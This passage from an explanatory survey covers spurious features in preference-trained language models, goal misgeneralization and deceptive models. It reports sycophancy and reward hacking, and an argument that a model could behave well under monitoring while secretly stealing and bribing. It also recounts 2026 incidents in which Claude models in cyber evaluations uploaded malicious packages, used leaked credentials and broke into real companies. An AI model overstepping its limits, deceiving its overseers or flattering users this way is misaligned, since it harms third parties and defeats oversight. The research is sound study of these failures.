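Shah and colleagues also worry that such failures could spread. If many powerful AI systems are in use, a change in one feature that was fixed during training might cause a few of them to fail, which would make the world less like the others' training data and cause more failures. How likely this is depends partly on how many fixed features matter. They propose estimating that number by changing such features at test time and counting how often the agent pursues a wrong goal, though researchers could test only the features they had thought of.

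## Spurious features in language models trained on preferences

Developers train language models on people's judgements of their answers, and these models have acquired preferences that nobody intended. For example, many favor long answers, or answers that agree with the user. Such a model falls between the classifiers and the agents of the earlier sections. It learns from labelled examples, as a classifier does, but it learns which outputs to prefer, which is closer to a goal.

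### Learning from comparisons

In preference training, someone compares two answers to the same prompt x and picks the better one. Call the winner y_w and the loser y_l. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons in two stages. First, developers train a reward model, which gives every answer a score r(x, y). They usually assume that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores (the Bradley-Terry model):

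P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores 1 point higher has a 73% chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

In the second stage, the language model π learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Training maximizes the average score r(x, y) minus a penalty, β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where π_ref is the model before this stage and the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from it.

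Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, with the loss

−log σ(β · log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

The loss falls as the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's grows relative to the same ratio under π_ref. The expression inside σ, the margin, measures how strongly the model prefers the winner. As with ERM, neither method takes into account why the winner was better.

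### Length, agreement and apparent success

Length is the best-known spurious feature of answers. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer answers win more often in preference datasets, so a reward model can lower its loss by scoring them higher.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length, and a correct answer padded to more than twice that length. The oldest reward model did no better than chance at telling the two shorter answers apart, but usually preferred the padded correct answer to the wrong one. Several newer models instead penalized padding. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

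A second spurious feature is agreement with the user, or sycophancy. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model got right, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. They also penalized doubt. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure".

The third feature, apparent success, is how successful an answer looks to the judge. In the earlier simulated claw example, the judges were fooled, so the feedback was wrong. But apparent success can be a spurious feature even if no judge is fooled, because good answers usually look good too. It is probably the most worrying of the three, since a capable model might find ways to look successful without succeeding.

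Biased judges are one source of these preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes how RLHF strengthens such a bias. The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model originally agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 1 point above every correction. Agreement rises to 40% with β = 1 and to 65% with β = 0.5.

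To measure how common such rewards are, Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which the user was mistaken and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake for each prompt. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

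One explanation for sycophancy in language models is that the people judging answers prefer agreeable ones, perhaps because they share the user's mistake. If so, the feedback is at fault, and more careful judges would help. This leaves open whether a model trained on perfectly careful judgements would still learn to value agreement.

### What correct labels leave open

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, argue that it generally would. They describe each answer by a list of numbers φ, some for core features and some for spurious ones, and study a log-linear policy:

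π(y | x) ∝ exp(θ · φ(x, y))

Training can change only the weights θ. A further assumption is that judges care only about core features, so changing only an answer's spurious features would never change anyone's preference.

Let Δφ be the winner's features minus the loser's, and θ̃ the change in the weights since the start of preference training. The DPO loss then becomes

−log σ(β · θ̃ · Δφ)

This is logistic regression, a standard statistical method, applied to the differences between answers. It has no general closed-form solution, so Moya and colleagues assume that margins are small and replace the curve σ(z) with the straight line 1/2 + z/4. The average gradient is then

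−(β/2) · μ + (β²/4) · Σ θ̃

where μ is the mean of Δφ and Σ is its second-moment matrix, which holds the average product of each pair of feature differences. Training settles where the gradient is zero:

Σ θ̃ = (2/β) · μ

A spurious feature can gain weight in two ways. If winners have more of it than losers on average, its entry in μ is positive, and it gains weight from the first step of training, when θ̃ is zero and the gradient is −(β/2) · μ. If winners and losers have equal amounts on average, the feature can still get a nonzero weight if it correlates with a core feature, because the matrix links their weights. Moya and colleagues prove that either condition gives spurious features some weight, unless the two effects cancel.

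The number of comparisons doesn't appear in the equation, so more data from the same source doesn't change the solution. The model's shortfall on a new distribution therefore combines estimation error, which shrinks with more such data, and error from the distribution shift, which remains.

### A case with two features

Suppose there is one core feature and one spurious feature, and β = 1. Winners lead losers by 0.5 on each feature on average. Both second moments are 1, and the average product of the two differences is 0.8. The weights have to satisfy

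θ_core + 0.8 · θ_spurious = 1

0.8 · θ_core + θ_spurious = 1

Both weights are 1/1.8, or 0.56. The model values the spurious feature as much as the core one.

Solving for the spurious weight alone shows where it comes from:

θ_spurious = 2 · (0.5 − 0.8 · 0.5) / (1 − 0.8²) = 2 · 0.1 / 0.36 = 0.56

Given how the two features vary together, a core lead of 0.5 would account for a spurious lead of 0.4. The actual spurious lead is 0.5, and the extra 0.1 produces the entire weight on the spurious feature.

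This exception matters because it includes the case where judges choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, with scores that are a weighted sum of the core features. DPO is then fitting exactly the right model, and with unlimited data it gives spurious features no additional weight, however strongly they correlate with the core ones. Whether correct labels fail therefore depends on whether a spurious feature helps predict the winner beyond what the model can infer from the core features. Such features may well be common, because a model rarely has access to everything that makes an answer good. The ice cream seller's model likewise relied on shorts because it had no weather data.

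### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in spurious features. Developers pick the "winner" at random and leave the DPO loss unchanged.

Because the labels are random, the average difference between winner and loser is zero across the ties. The core features are equal within each pair, so ties add to Σ only in the spurious directions. If a share α of the data consists of ordinary pairs, the equation becomes

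[α · Σ + (1 − α) · Σ_tie] θ̃ = (2α/β) · μ

In the two-feature case, let 30% of the pairs be ties that differ by 1 in the spurious feature. Then

0.70 · θ_core + 0.56 · θ_spurious = 0.7

0.56 · θ_core + 1.00 · θ_spurious = 0.7

The core weight rises to 0.80 and the spurious weight falls to 0.25. The table also gives the average margin by which the model prefers the better answer, first with the training correlation and then with that answer's lead on the spurious feature reversed from 0.5 to −0.5.

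| Share of ties | Core weight | Spurious weight | Average margin, as in training | Average margin, spurious lead reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| 30% | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.37 |

Random labels may look like wasted data, but they do teach the model something. If it prefers one answer in a tie by a margin m, its average loss over the two possible labels is

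−½ · [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

The average loss is 0.69 when the two responses get equal scores (m = 0) and 0.81 when m = 1 or −1, so training favors equal scores. Since the core features are equal, the model can reach equal scores only by giving less weight to the spurious differences.

Ties, or pairs of equally good answers, weaken a correlation in the training data, as do the 2% of CoinRun levels with a misplaced coin. But to build a counterexample, such as a short answer that beats a long one, designers have to know which spurious feature to target. Ties don't require this, because two equally good answers may differ in many ways at once, including some that nobody has thought of, and training on them reduces the weight on all of those differences. It doesn't reduce the weight on features that are the same in both answers.

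### The hotel test

To test this on a language model, Moya and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to choose between invented hotels. They calculated each hotel's quality from details such as its price, star rating and distance from the user's destination. Seven other details, including the street number, the age of the building and the number of employees, had no effect on quality but correlated almost perfectly with it in the 5,000 training pairs.

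The researchers tried two kinds of ties, which made up 30% of the training data. In informative ties, two hotels of nearly equal quality had opposite extremes of the spurious details, with the better-looking one chosen at random. In uninformative ties, the spurious details followed quality as usual, so the two hotels looked much alike.

| Training data | Accuracy, correlation as in training | Accuracy, correlation removed | Accuracy, correlation reversed |
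|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Informative ties raised accuracy on the reversed test by 23 points without lowering accuracy on ordinary hotels. The uninformative ties added just as much data, so the extra data can't explain why the informative ones did better. In a separate series of runs, the first 10% of ties produced about half of the improvement obtained with 50%.

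With informative ties, the model did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was absent, which is odd if the model still gave the spurious details some positive weight. This may be because two hotels of almost equal quality can have very different details when the details are assigned at random, but only slightly different ones when the correlation is reversed.

Moya and colleagues also used a small neural network and artificial features to test whether more data would help. With the correlation reversed, accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 ordinary pairs. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, accuracy reached about 70% with enough data.

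### Choosing which ties to use

Some ties are more useful than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, an October follow-up, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) calculate that the update a tie makes to the weights is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the model's margin on that tie after ordinary preference training. A tie therefore has no effect if the model is already indifferent, and a tie with a margin of 2 produces an update about 15 times as large as one with a margin of 0.1.

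The simplest selection rule is therefore to keep the ties on which the model has the strongest preference in either direction. The researchers prove that this is the best rule on average among those that use only margins, provided the spurious differences follow a particular bell-shaped distribution. They also tried a more computationally demanding rule, which estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. The two rules did about equally well on a new hotel task, and the simple rule did better on a task with emojis.

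Both tasks used the same Llama model and a pool of 2,000 ties. In the new hotel task, quality included a random component that the descriptions didn't reveal. The spurious details tracked total quality, including this component, so in training they gave the model real information it couldn't get from price or star rating. Without ties, the model chose correctly 30.5% of the time when the correlation was reversed. Adding 500 random ties raised this to 74.6%, and adding the 500 with the largest margins raised it to 92.1%.

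The emoji task used real prompts and answers from a safety dataset. The safe answer was always the better one, and the researchers inserted blue diamonds into both answers, usually more into the safe one. To make a tie, they paired a safe answer with a copy that had no diamonds. With the correlation reversed, accuracy was 59.3% with 500 random ties and 68.4% with 500 selected ones. However, using all 2,000 ties lowered accuracy on data like the training set from 96.1% to 92.6%.

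Ties worked less well when added after the initial training. When Moya, Matlia and colleagues continued training a finished hotel model with all 2,000 ties added, it reached 80.2% on the reversed test, compared with 95.3% for a model trained with ties from the start. After this extra training, the model also reacted slightly more strongly to changes in the spurious details, even though its accuracy had improved. A better score on a reversed test therefore doesn't prove that a model has stopped using the shortcut.

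### Shortcuts in reward models

In RLHF, the reward model learns from preference comparisons, and the language model then learns from the reward model. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) proposes treating reward hacking in this setting as shortcut learning. The reward model relies on length or flattery because these predict which response was preferred in its training data, and the language model then learns to produce long or flattering responses.

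This describes the reward model well, which is a kind of classifier. But the language model is then trained on a faulty reward, so the reward model's shortcut becomes reward misspecification for the language model. DPO has no separate reward model, so the language model learns the shortcut itself, even though every label may be correct. This is closer to goal misgeneralization. The mathematics of the two cases is nearly the same, since Moya and colleagues show that training a linear reward model is a special case of their DPO analysis.

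Ye and colleagues developed a method called PRISM, which scores each answer on a list of suspected shortcuts and penalizes the reward model if its rewards correlate with those scores. One of its penalties is

Σ_j corr(r, Φ_j)²

where Φ_j is the score for shortcut j. Simple rules measure length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates features such as sycophancy. PRISM scored 87.8 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 87.0 for the next best method listed. On RM-Bench, where style can mislead a reward model, it had the best average, 71.0%. On the hardest part of that test, however, it got 46.9%, and another model got 53.0%.

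The method's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, but this result is less impressive because the training penalized correlations of this kind. The method also works only for features that someone has listed, and the list includes helpfulness, which most designers would consider a core feature.

Removing one shortcut may make a model rely more on another. *Reward Bias Substitution* attributes this to reward models using several correlated spurious features, each carrying some information about quality. If developers penalize length, for instance, the model can still get some of the same information from formatting or tone.

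### Other training methods

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate good answers, and KTO, which learns from answers marked individually as good or bad. They trained Llama models of three sizes on nine datasets, with a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples.

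No method was best everywhere. The table gives average accuracy on three of the tasks.

| Task and spurious pattern | SFT, 10% → 90% | DPO, 10% → 90% | KTO, 10% → 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: correct answers always between 1 and 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
| Questions about a text: good answers contain a particular word | 47% → 47% | 31% → 31% | 31% → 31% |
| Questions about a text: the good answer is always "no answer" | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |

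In the last task, SFT did best with little contamination and worst with a lot, probably because it learned to imitate the refusals. In the second, the pattern made no difference to any of the methods. The models may still have learned the shortcut without losing accuracy, because adding an unnecessary word rarely makes an answer wrong. Shuieh and colleagues tested on broader data but, unlike the hotel tests, didn't reverse the correlation.

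### Whether judges can recognize a tie

In the hotel tests, the researchers knew each hotel's quality because they had written the formula for it. With real answers, someone has to judge whether two are equally good, and the features that distort other judgements can distort this one too.

Suppose a judge unconsciously counts one unit of the spurious feature as half a unit of the core feature. When two answers seem equal to this judge, the one with more of the spurious feature is actually slightly worse. If 30% of the data in the two-feature case are false ties of this kind, with a spurious difference of 1 and a core difference of −0.5, the core weight becomes 0.68 and the spurious weight 0.42. With true ties the weights are 0.80 and 0.25, and without any ties both are 0.56. False ties still help in this example, but adding more would only bring the model's ratio of spurious to core weight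 closer to the judge's own ratio of one half.

Moya and colleagues point out that ties needn't be exact, as long as the difference in quality is small compared with the spurious difference. Their hotel ties were approximate. They leave open how much error the method can tolerate and how to collect ties on a large scale.

As with the blue diamonds, editing a single answer avoids the need to compare two. This should work for formatting and perhaps for length, but it is harder for agreement, because an answer that endorses a user's mistake is worse than one that corrects it. Developers could use matters of taste instead, where agreeing and disagreeing may be equally good, but a model that learned to be indifferent between the two on such questions might still flatter users about facts.

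Another method, RRM, pairs two answers written for other prompts and labels them a tie because neither answers the current prompt. This doesn't require anyone to identify a spurious feature. However, Moya, Matlia and colleagues note that such answers usually differ in core content as well as in spurious features, so their theory doesn't cover these pairs.

### From linear theory to large models

The theory assumes that margins are small and that training changes only the weights on a fixed set of features. In the two-feature case, a typical margin is about 1, where the linear approximation to σ is still good: it gives 0.75, and the true value is 0.73. At a margin of 3 it gives 1.25, which is impossible for a probability. For strongly trained models, the equations are therefore better for predicting which features will gain weight than for calculating how much.

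Some biases are also more complicated than a single weight. Fein and colleagues tried to remove biases from reward models by finding the direction in a model's internal activations that separates, for example, long answers from short ones, and subtracting it. In the oldest model, this reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07. The method failed for agreement because it made the models less likely to agree with users whether they were right or wrong. Fein and colleagues conclude that these models' representation of agreement overlaps with useful information. Tie training might still work, since it doesn't require a single direction, but a theory with separate core and spurious features describes such a model poorly.

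The experiments on neural networks and language models are encouraging, because ties helped even where the linear assumptions don't hold. But the experiments are small, and the main language model has about a billion parameters. Moya, Matlia and colleagues repeated their tests on Qwen3-4B, which is about four times as large, with only one run per setting. On the reversed hotel test, that model scored 12.7% without ties and about 82% with all 2,000 ties.

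In all of these tests, the researchers created the spurious correlation themselves and knew how to break it. They did not try tie training on sycophancy or on apparent success. A tie for apparent success would be two equally good pieces of work, one of which looks much better. A judge who could reliably recognize such a pair could already distinguish real quality from apparent quality.

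## Agents that change or recognize their circumstances

Research on shortcuts usually assumes that a distribution shift comes from outside the model and that the model doesn't recognize when it is being tested. A capable agent can violate both assumptions. They hold for a Waterbirds classifier because its output for one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph, and nothing in a test photograph marks it as a test.

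### Shifts that the agent causes

When Shah and colleagues tested their shield-collecting agent, the only change they made was to lengthen the episodes. The agent itself then caused the shift in its circumstances by using its shields to destroy the monsters. A less skilful agent would probably have stayed in familiar circumstances for longer. Agents trained on longer episodes had already encountered the later, safer stage of the game, where they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

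Another of their agents never stopped learning. It moved around a grid of trees and got a reward for each tree it chopped down. New trees grew faster when more trees were standing, and very slowly when none were. Nobody reset the grid, and there was no separate test, so the agent's training data at any moment was everything that had happened to it.

The best strategy is to cut sparingly when trees are scarce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each standing tree produces 0.05 new trees per step. Eight trees then produce 0.4 new trees per step, while one tree produces 0.05. An agent that cuts seven of the eight gains seven trees at once but loses 0.35 trees per step from then on, so it is worse off after 20 steps.

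At first the agent moved at random and cut little, and the grid usually held ten trees. Its reward rose as it got better at cutting. Around the peak, it was cutting even when only one to three trees remained, and it deforested most of the 256 copies of the grid it ran on. It then got almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to wait until there were at least seven trees before cutting. In other runs, trees could not regrow on an empty grid, but the agent still cut down the last one and could not recover.

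Until the peak, the agent had been too unskilled to run out of trees, so cutting faster had always increased its reward. Its experience fitted "cut as fast as possible" and "cut sustainably" equally well. Shah and colleagues therefore count this as goal misgeneralization, but that is debatable because their definition requires the agent to be capable of cutting sustainably, which it took a long time to learn. It may not yet have learned how trees regrow. Either way, the agent's growing skill caused the shift, and further training corrected the agent only after it had done the damage.

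### From predicting to acting

A similar problem can arise when people use a model to make decisions after training it only to make predictions. Suppose a shop's staff put popular products on the front shelf and unpopular ones at the back. Popular products sell out 80% of the time and unpopular ones 20%, wherever they are placed. A model that is given only the shelf positions will learn that products at the front sell out 80% of the time, which is a good prediction as long as the staff arrange the shelves.

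If the model takes over the job, it will move unpopular products to the front and predict that 80% of them will sell out, but only 20% will. Once half the products at the front are unpopular, the sell-out rate for the whole front shelf falls to 50%, so the model's own actions have made its prediction wrong. Like the shorts in the ice cream example, shelf position is correlated with sales but doesn't cause them.

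A model that acts on correlations of this kind can create situations that its training data didn't cover. It may then act incompetently, as in the shop. But if its representation of its goal depends on such a correlation, it could competently pursue the wrong goal.

The danger is greatest for models trained only on observations. A model that rearranged shelves during training would learn that doing so doesn't help. Many language models are now trained partly by acting and seeing the results. Their training text also covers cause and effect at length, though a model that can explain the difference between correlation and causation may still fail to apply it when choosing an action. Training through action helps only if the training environment responds as the real one would. Training in the real world avoids this problem, but a mistake there can do harm before the model learns from it.

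### The intended model and the deceptive one

Moving the coin in CoinRun was informative because the agent could not recognize the new levels as a test. An agent that recognized them might go for the coin during the test and run past it afterwards. Shah and colleagues base an argument about highly capable systems on this possibility.

1. Training selects a model by a score, and the score depends only on what the model does in training.
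2. One possible model is very knowledgeable and does the task as its designers intend.
3. Another is equally knowledgeable but has a different goal. It knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly, and that it would then fail to achieve that goal.
4. The model with the different goal therefore behaves well in training and gets the same score as the intended one.
5. So a high score doesn't show which of the two models training has produced, even if the feedback was always correct.

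If training has produced the deceptive model, it will look for ways to escape human oversight, and the outcome could be catastrophic.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the description of the deceptive model assumes a lot. The model must have a goal that extends beyond its training and understand its situation well enough to see what it would lose by behaving badly. The CoinRun agent saw only the game screen and could not have known that anyone might switch it off.

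Shah and colleagues illustrate how a system might come to meet these conditions with a story they consider quite implausible as written. A company trains an AI system to write code, and programmers accept its work by clicking "merge". The system's actual goal is to get people to click that button, and for a long time the best way to do so is to write useful code. Then it reads enough on the internet to understand that it is a neural network, and that researchers are monitoring it and would shut it down if it did anything catastrophic. It keeps behaving well where they can see it, but secretly steals money to bribe people to click. Its goal stays the same throughout, and its new knowledge has much the same effect as the tree-cutting agent's growing skill.

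Friedl and colleagues' proof that correct feedback cannot rule out a wrong goal also applies to honesty, and it doesn't require a scheming agent. Suppose developers train a system to answer questions about the weather but have no measurements of sunshine. One system might report its best estimate of the sunshine, while another might give whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. Both would receive the same feedback.

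The obvious objection is that these arguments show what could happen but not how likely it is. If both models always behave identically in training, their good behaviour is no evidence of which one training has produced, just as more CoinRun levels with a solid wall could not distinguish "move right" from "reach the wall". Shah and colleagues largely accept this, writing that inductive biases will typically make one outcome much more likely than the other, and that many of their examples are little evidence of frequency because they designed them to fail. The objection seems correct, but it is reassuring only if there is already reason to think the bad outcome was unlikely.

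Deception might be easier to detect than an ordinary shortcut in one respect. A deceptive model must contain information about what its designers wanted, since otherwise it would have no reason to hide anything, whereas a classifier that relies on the background needn't contain any. Shah and colleagues hope that tools for examining a model's internal states could find this information, or that other models could help reveal it. They add that training might then produce a model that evades the tools as well.

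### Alice and Bob

There is considerable evidence that the most capable models can often distinguish artificial tests from real use. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) cite this evidence in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* as one reason to expect that generalization will become harder to control. They built a small language model whose behaviour depends on an explicit label, then studied the effects of further training.

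The model answers the same multiple-choice science questions under two labels, "Distribution: A" and "Distribution: B". Barzdukas and colleagues first trained it to imitate two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the opposite. Each begins by giving their name, which shows who is answering. After training on 1,500 examples, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

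Barzdukas and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. The model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 on the same questions under label B. Training under label B had the opposite effect. This changed which character answered and did not make the model worse at science, since it had answered about 65% of the questions correctly before any of this training.

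A simple equation accounts for this. If the model is a mixture of policies πᵢ with weights wᵢ,

π(y | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · πᵢ(y | x)

and training can change only the weights, through a score ηᵢ for each policy with wᵢ proportional to exp(ηᵢ), then each score changes at the rate

wᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

where rᵢ is the policy's average reward in training and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture. Suppose Alice earns 0.6 under label A, Bob earns 0, and each has a weight of 0.5. The mixture earns 0.3, so Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Bob's weight eventually approaches zero, and with it the model's willingness to answer under label B.

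The equation also applies to policies that do equally well in training, as the intended and deceptive models do. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, in this simplified setting, if two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight increases its lead as training suppresses policies with lower reward.

Accuracy outside the training distribution also fell to zero with three other language models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and when two different sets of questions replaced the artificial labels. In a larger version with six labels and twenty policies, each answering under three labels, training on A, D and F gave an accuracy of about 60% on those three labels and 0% on the other three.

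Another experiment used years instead of labels to examine the idea that developers can handle changing circumstances by regularly training a model on its latest tasks. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of three policies, which answered questions dated up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. At first the model followed the 2024 policy 78% of the time. After training on questions from 2025, it followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time, and after training on questions from 2026, it followed the 2026 policy 96% of the time. The 2026 policy also answers questions from 2025, so the model could have adopted it after the first update. It adopted the 2025 policy instead, which had three times as many examples in the original mixture, and this fits the result about ties.

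Each update fixed the latest problem but not the next one, and accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero throughout. None of the three policies answered these questions, so the model could improve on them only if reinforcement learning changed the policies themselves, which it did not.

Barzdukas and colleagues describe their constructions as deliberately simple and artificial, and don't expect natural failures to resemble them closely. They trained the model to refuse under certain conditions, and it needed no plan or understanding of its situation to do so. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about how often ordinary training creates such a mixture, but they do show that a model can improve steadily on its training tasks while coming to refuse identical tasks elsewhere.

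### Models that took the internet for a simulation

In several incidents in 2026, models were wrong about whether they were in a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, describes three of them, and the company found a fourth in August. All four began as exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a setup error had given it access.

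In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into a real security company's database. Throughout, the model's written reasoning mostly described the internet as a simulation.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been given false information and apparently believed it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) revises this view, concluding that the models interpreted the evidence with bias and pursued their task recklessly.

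### A shortcut, a wrong goal or neither

This is arguably a shortcut. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right during training. Anthropic suggests that this may have biased its models towards that conclusion whenever they are uncertain. If so, the assumption would resemble the background rule in Waterbirds.

Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence against this assumption. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of it, which classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's output had clearly identified about 1% as real. A model can represent a feature without relying on it, as last-layer retraining showed for classifiers.

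But if the mistaken belief had caused the behaviour, correcting the belief should have stopped it. Anthropic tested this by returning to certain points in the incident records, editing what the model had seen, and letting it continue. The table gives the results for Mythos 5 just before it committed to uploading the package, and for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target.

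| Model | What Anthropic added | How often the model went on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | nothing | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | evidence that the system was real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | a flat statement that the system was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | a record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | a notice from the system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all only reading |
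| Opus 4.7 | a note in the prompt prohibiting access | 0% |

The added evidence raised the share of cases in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, yet the model continued just as often. A false belief that the target was simulated therefore cannot be the whole explanation unless the model's statements were a poor guide to its beliefs, which is possible. When asked whether its actions might do real harm, it said yes in 13% of cases, and in 27% when the question came as a private note. Anthropic's tools for reading internal states also found some signs of unspoken doubt, but the company considers these inconclusive.

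The simulation explanation doesn't work for Opus 4.7, since the model recognized that its target was real. It assumed it had permission because it could reach the company from the exercise and the names matched. That inference could be a different shortcut, since anything a model can reach in a properly isolated exercise is probably part of the exercise.

The models kept pursuing the flag when they should have stopped, which suggests they had a wrong goal. Mythos 5 was apparently capable of stopping. It did so 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. This fits fairly closely with Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, in which a model could do the intended task with a little prompting but competently does something else.

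However, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, and some of the models pursued that task less single-mindedly than this suggests. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the fourth incident tried to abandon its exercise after accidentally making its target unreachable. The command failed, and the model tried seven more times. An internal research model broke into a real company's systems after its own target had shut down. When Anthropic replayed that moment with an explicit option to give up without penalty, the model took it every time within four turns, which an agent set on getting the flag no matter what would not have done.

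Goal misgeneralization also requires correct feedback in training, and here the feedback may have been partly wrong. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks, which reward models for exploiting loopholes, are the main reason some models try harder than others to escape an isolated environment. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained on such loopholes carried out a simulated attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary models did. But Anthropic found no single cause, and biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training wasn't directly rewarding it.

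So neither term fits well. The most useful clue may be a set of training tasks that Anthropic left out when it trained the released version of Mythos 5. These tasks are impossible to complete legitimately, and the model gets a reward only for accepting this and stopping. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), a version of Mythos 5 that trained on more of them averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Tasks like these distinguish "finish the task" from "finish the task if you may", much as CoinRun levels with a misplaced coin distinguish the coin from the right-hand end. On this reading, the problem began with a gap in the training data, as many shortcuts and wrong goals do.

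### Testing a model that may recognize the test

Anthropic also built simulated versions of these situations to see how newer models would behave. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would have done on the real internet. Recognizing a test seems to have made harmful actions more likely here, whereas the usual worry is that it will make a model behave better.

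Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Both explanations predict good behaviour in any test that a model recognizes. To decide between them, researchers would need tests that a model mistakes for real use, which Anthropic says are difficult to build.

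## What research on product reliability covers and what it leaves out

Companies lose money when their products fail, so they have a reason to remove shortcuts even if they never think about alignment. If that work also removed wrong goals, goal misgeneralization would need little research of its own. Whether it does depends partly on what researchers in each field count as a failure.

### Why researchers object to a correlation

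Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers to find out why researchers object to spurious correlations. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. Only 12 of the papers (4%) used a causal definition. Researchers more often objected to a correlation for one or more of four practical reasons, which Bell and Wang call frames. The table applies each frame to the pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize hospitals by a metal token on the scan.

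| Frame | Papers | Models should use only correlations that | What is wrong with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | 126 (44%) | hold for new data | it does badly at new hospitals |
| Relevance | 104 (36%) | bear on the task | the token has nothing to do with the lungs |
| Harmfulness | 80 (28%) | do no social or ethical harm | patients may get the wrong treatment |
| Human-likeness | 53 (18%) | a person would use | no doctor would diagnose that way |

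None of these framings distinguishes an agent that has lost its skill from one that still has it but uses it for a different goal. A CoinRun agent that falls off the first ledge and one that skillfully runs past the coin both fail to generalize, and both get no reward.

Bell and Wang also point out that researchers using the most common frame rarely specify which new data they mean, even though no rule can work for all possible data, since some of those data will break any correlation it relies on. They add that researchers typically investigate spurious correlations only after a model has failed on a test set. This policy is sensible for a product, because its developers know roughly who will use it, can collect examples from those users, and can stop when the error rate is low enough for the purpose.

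Someone worried about wrong goals needs more than a low error rate. They need evidence that the system would still pursue the intended goal in situations where different goals lead to different behaviour.

### The case that reliability work will be enough

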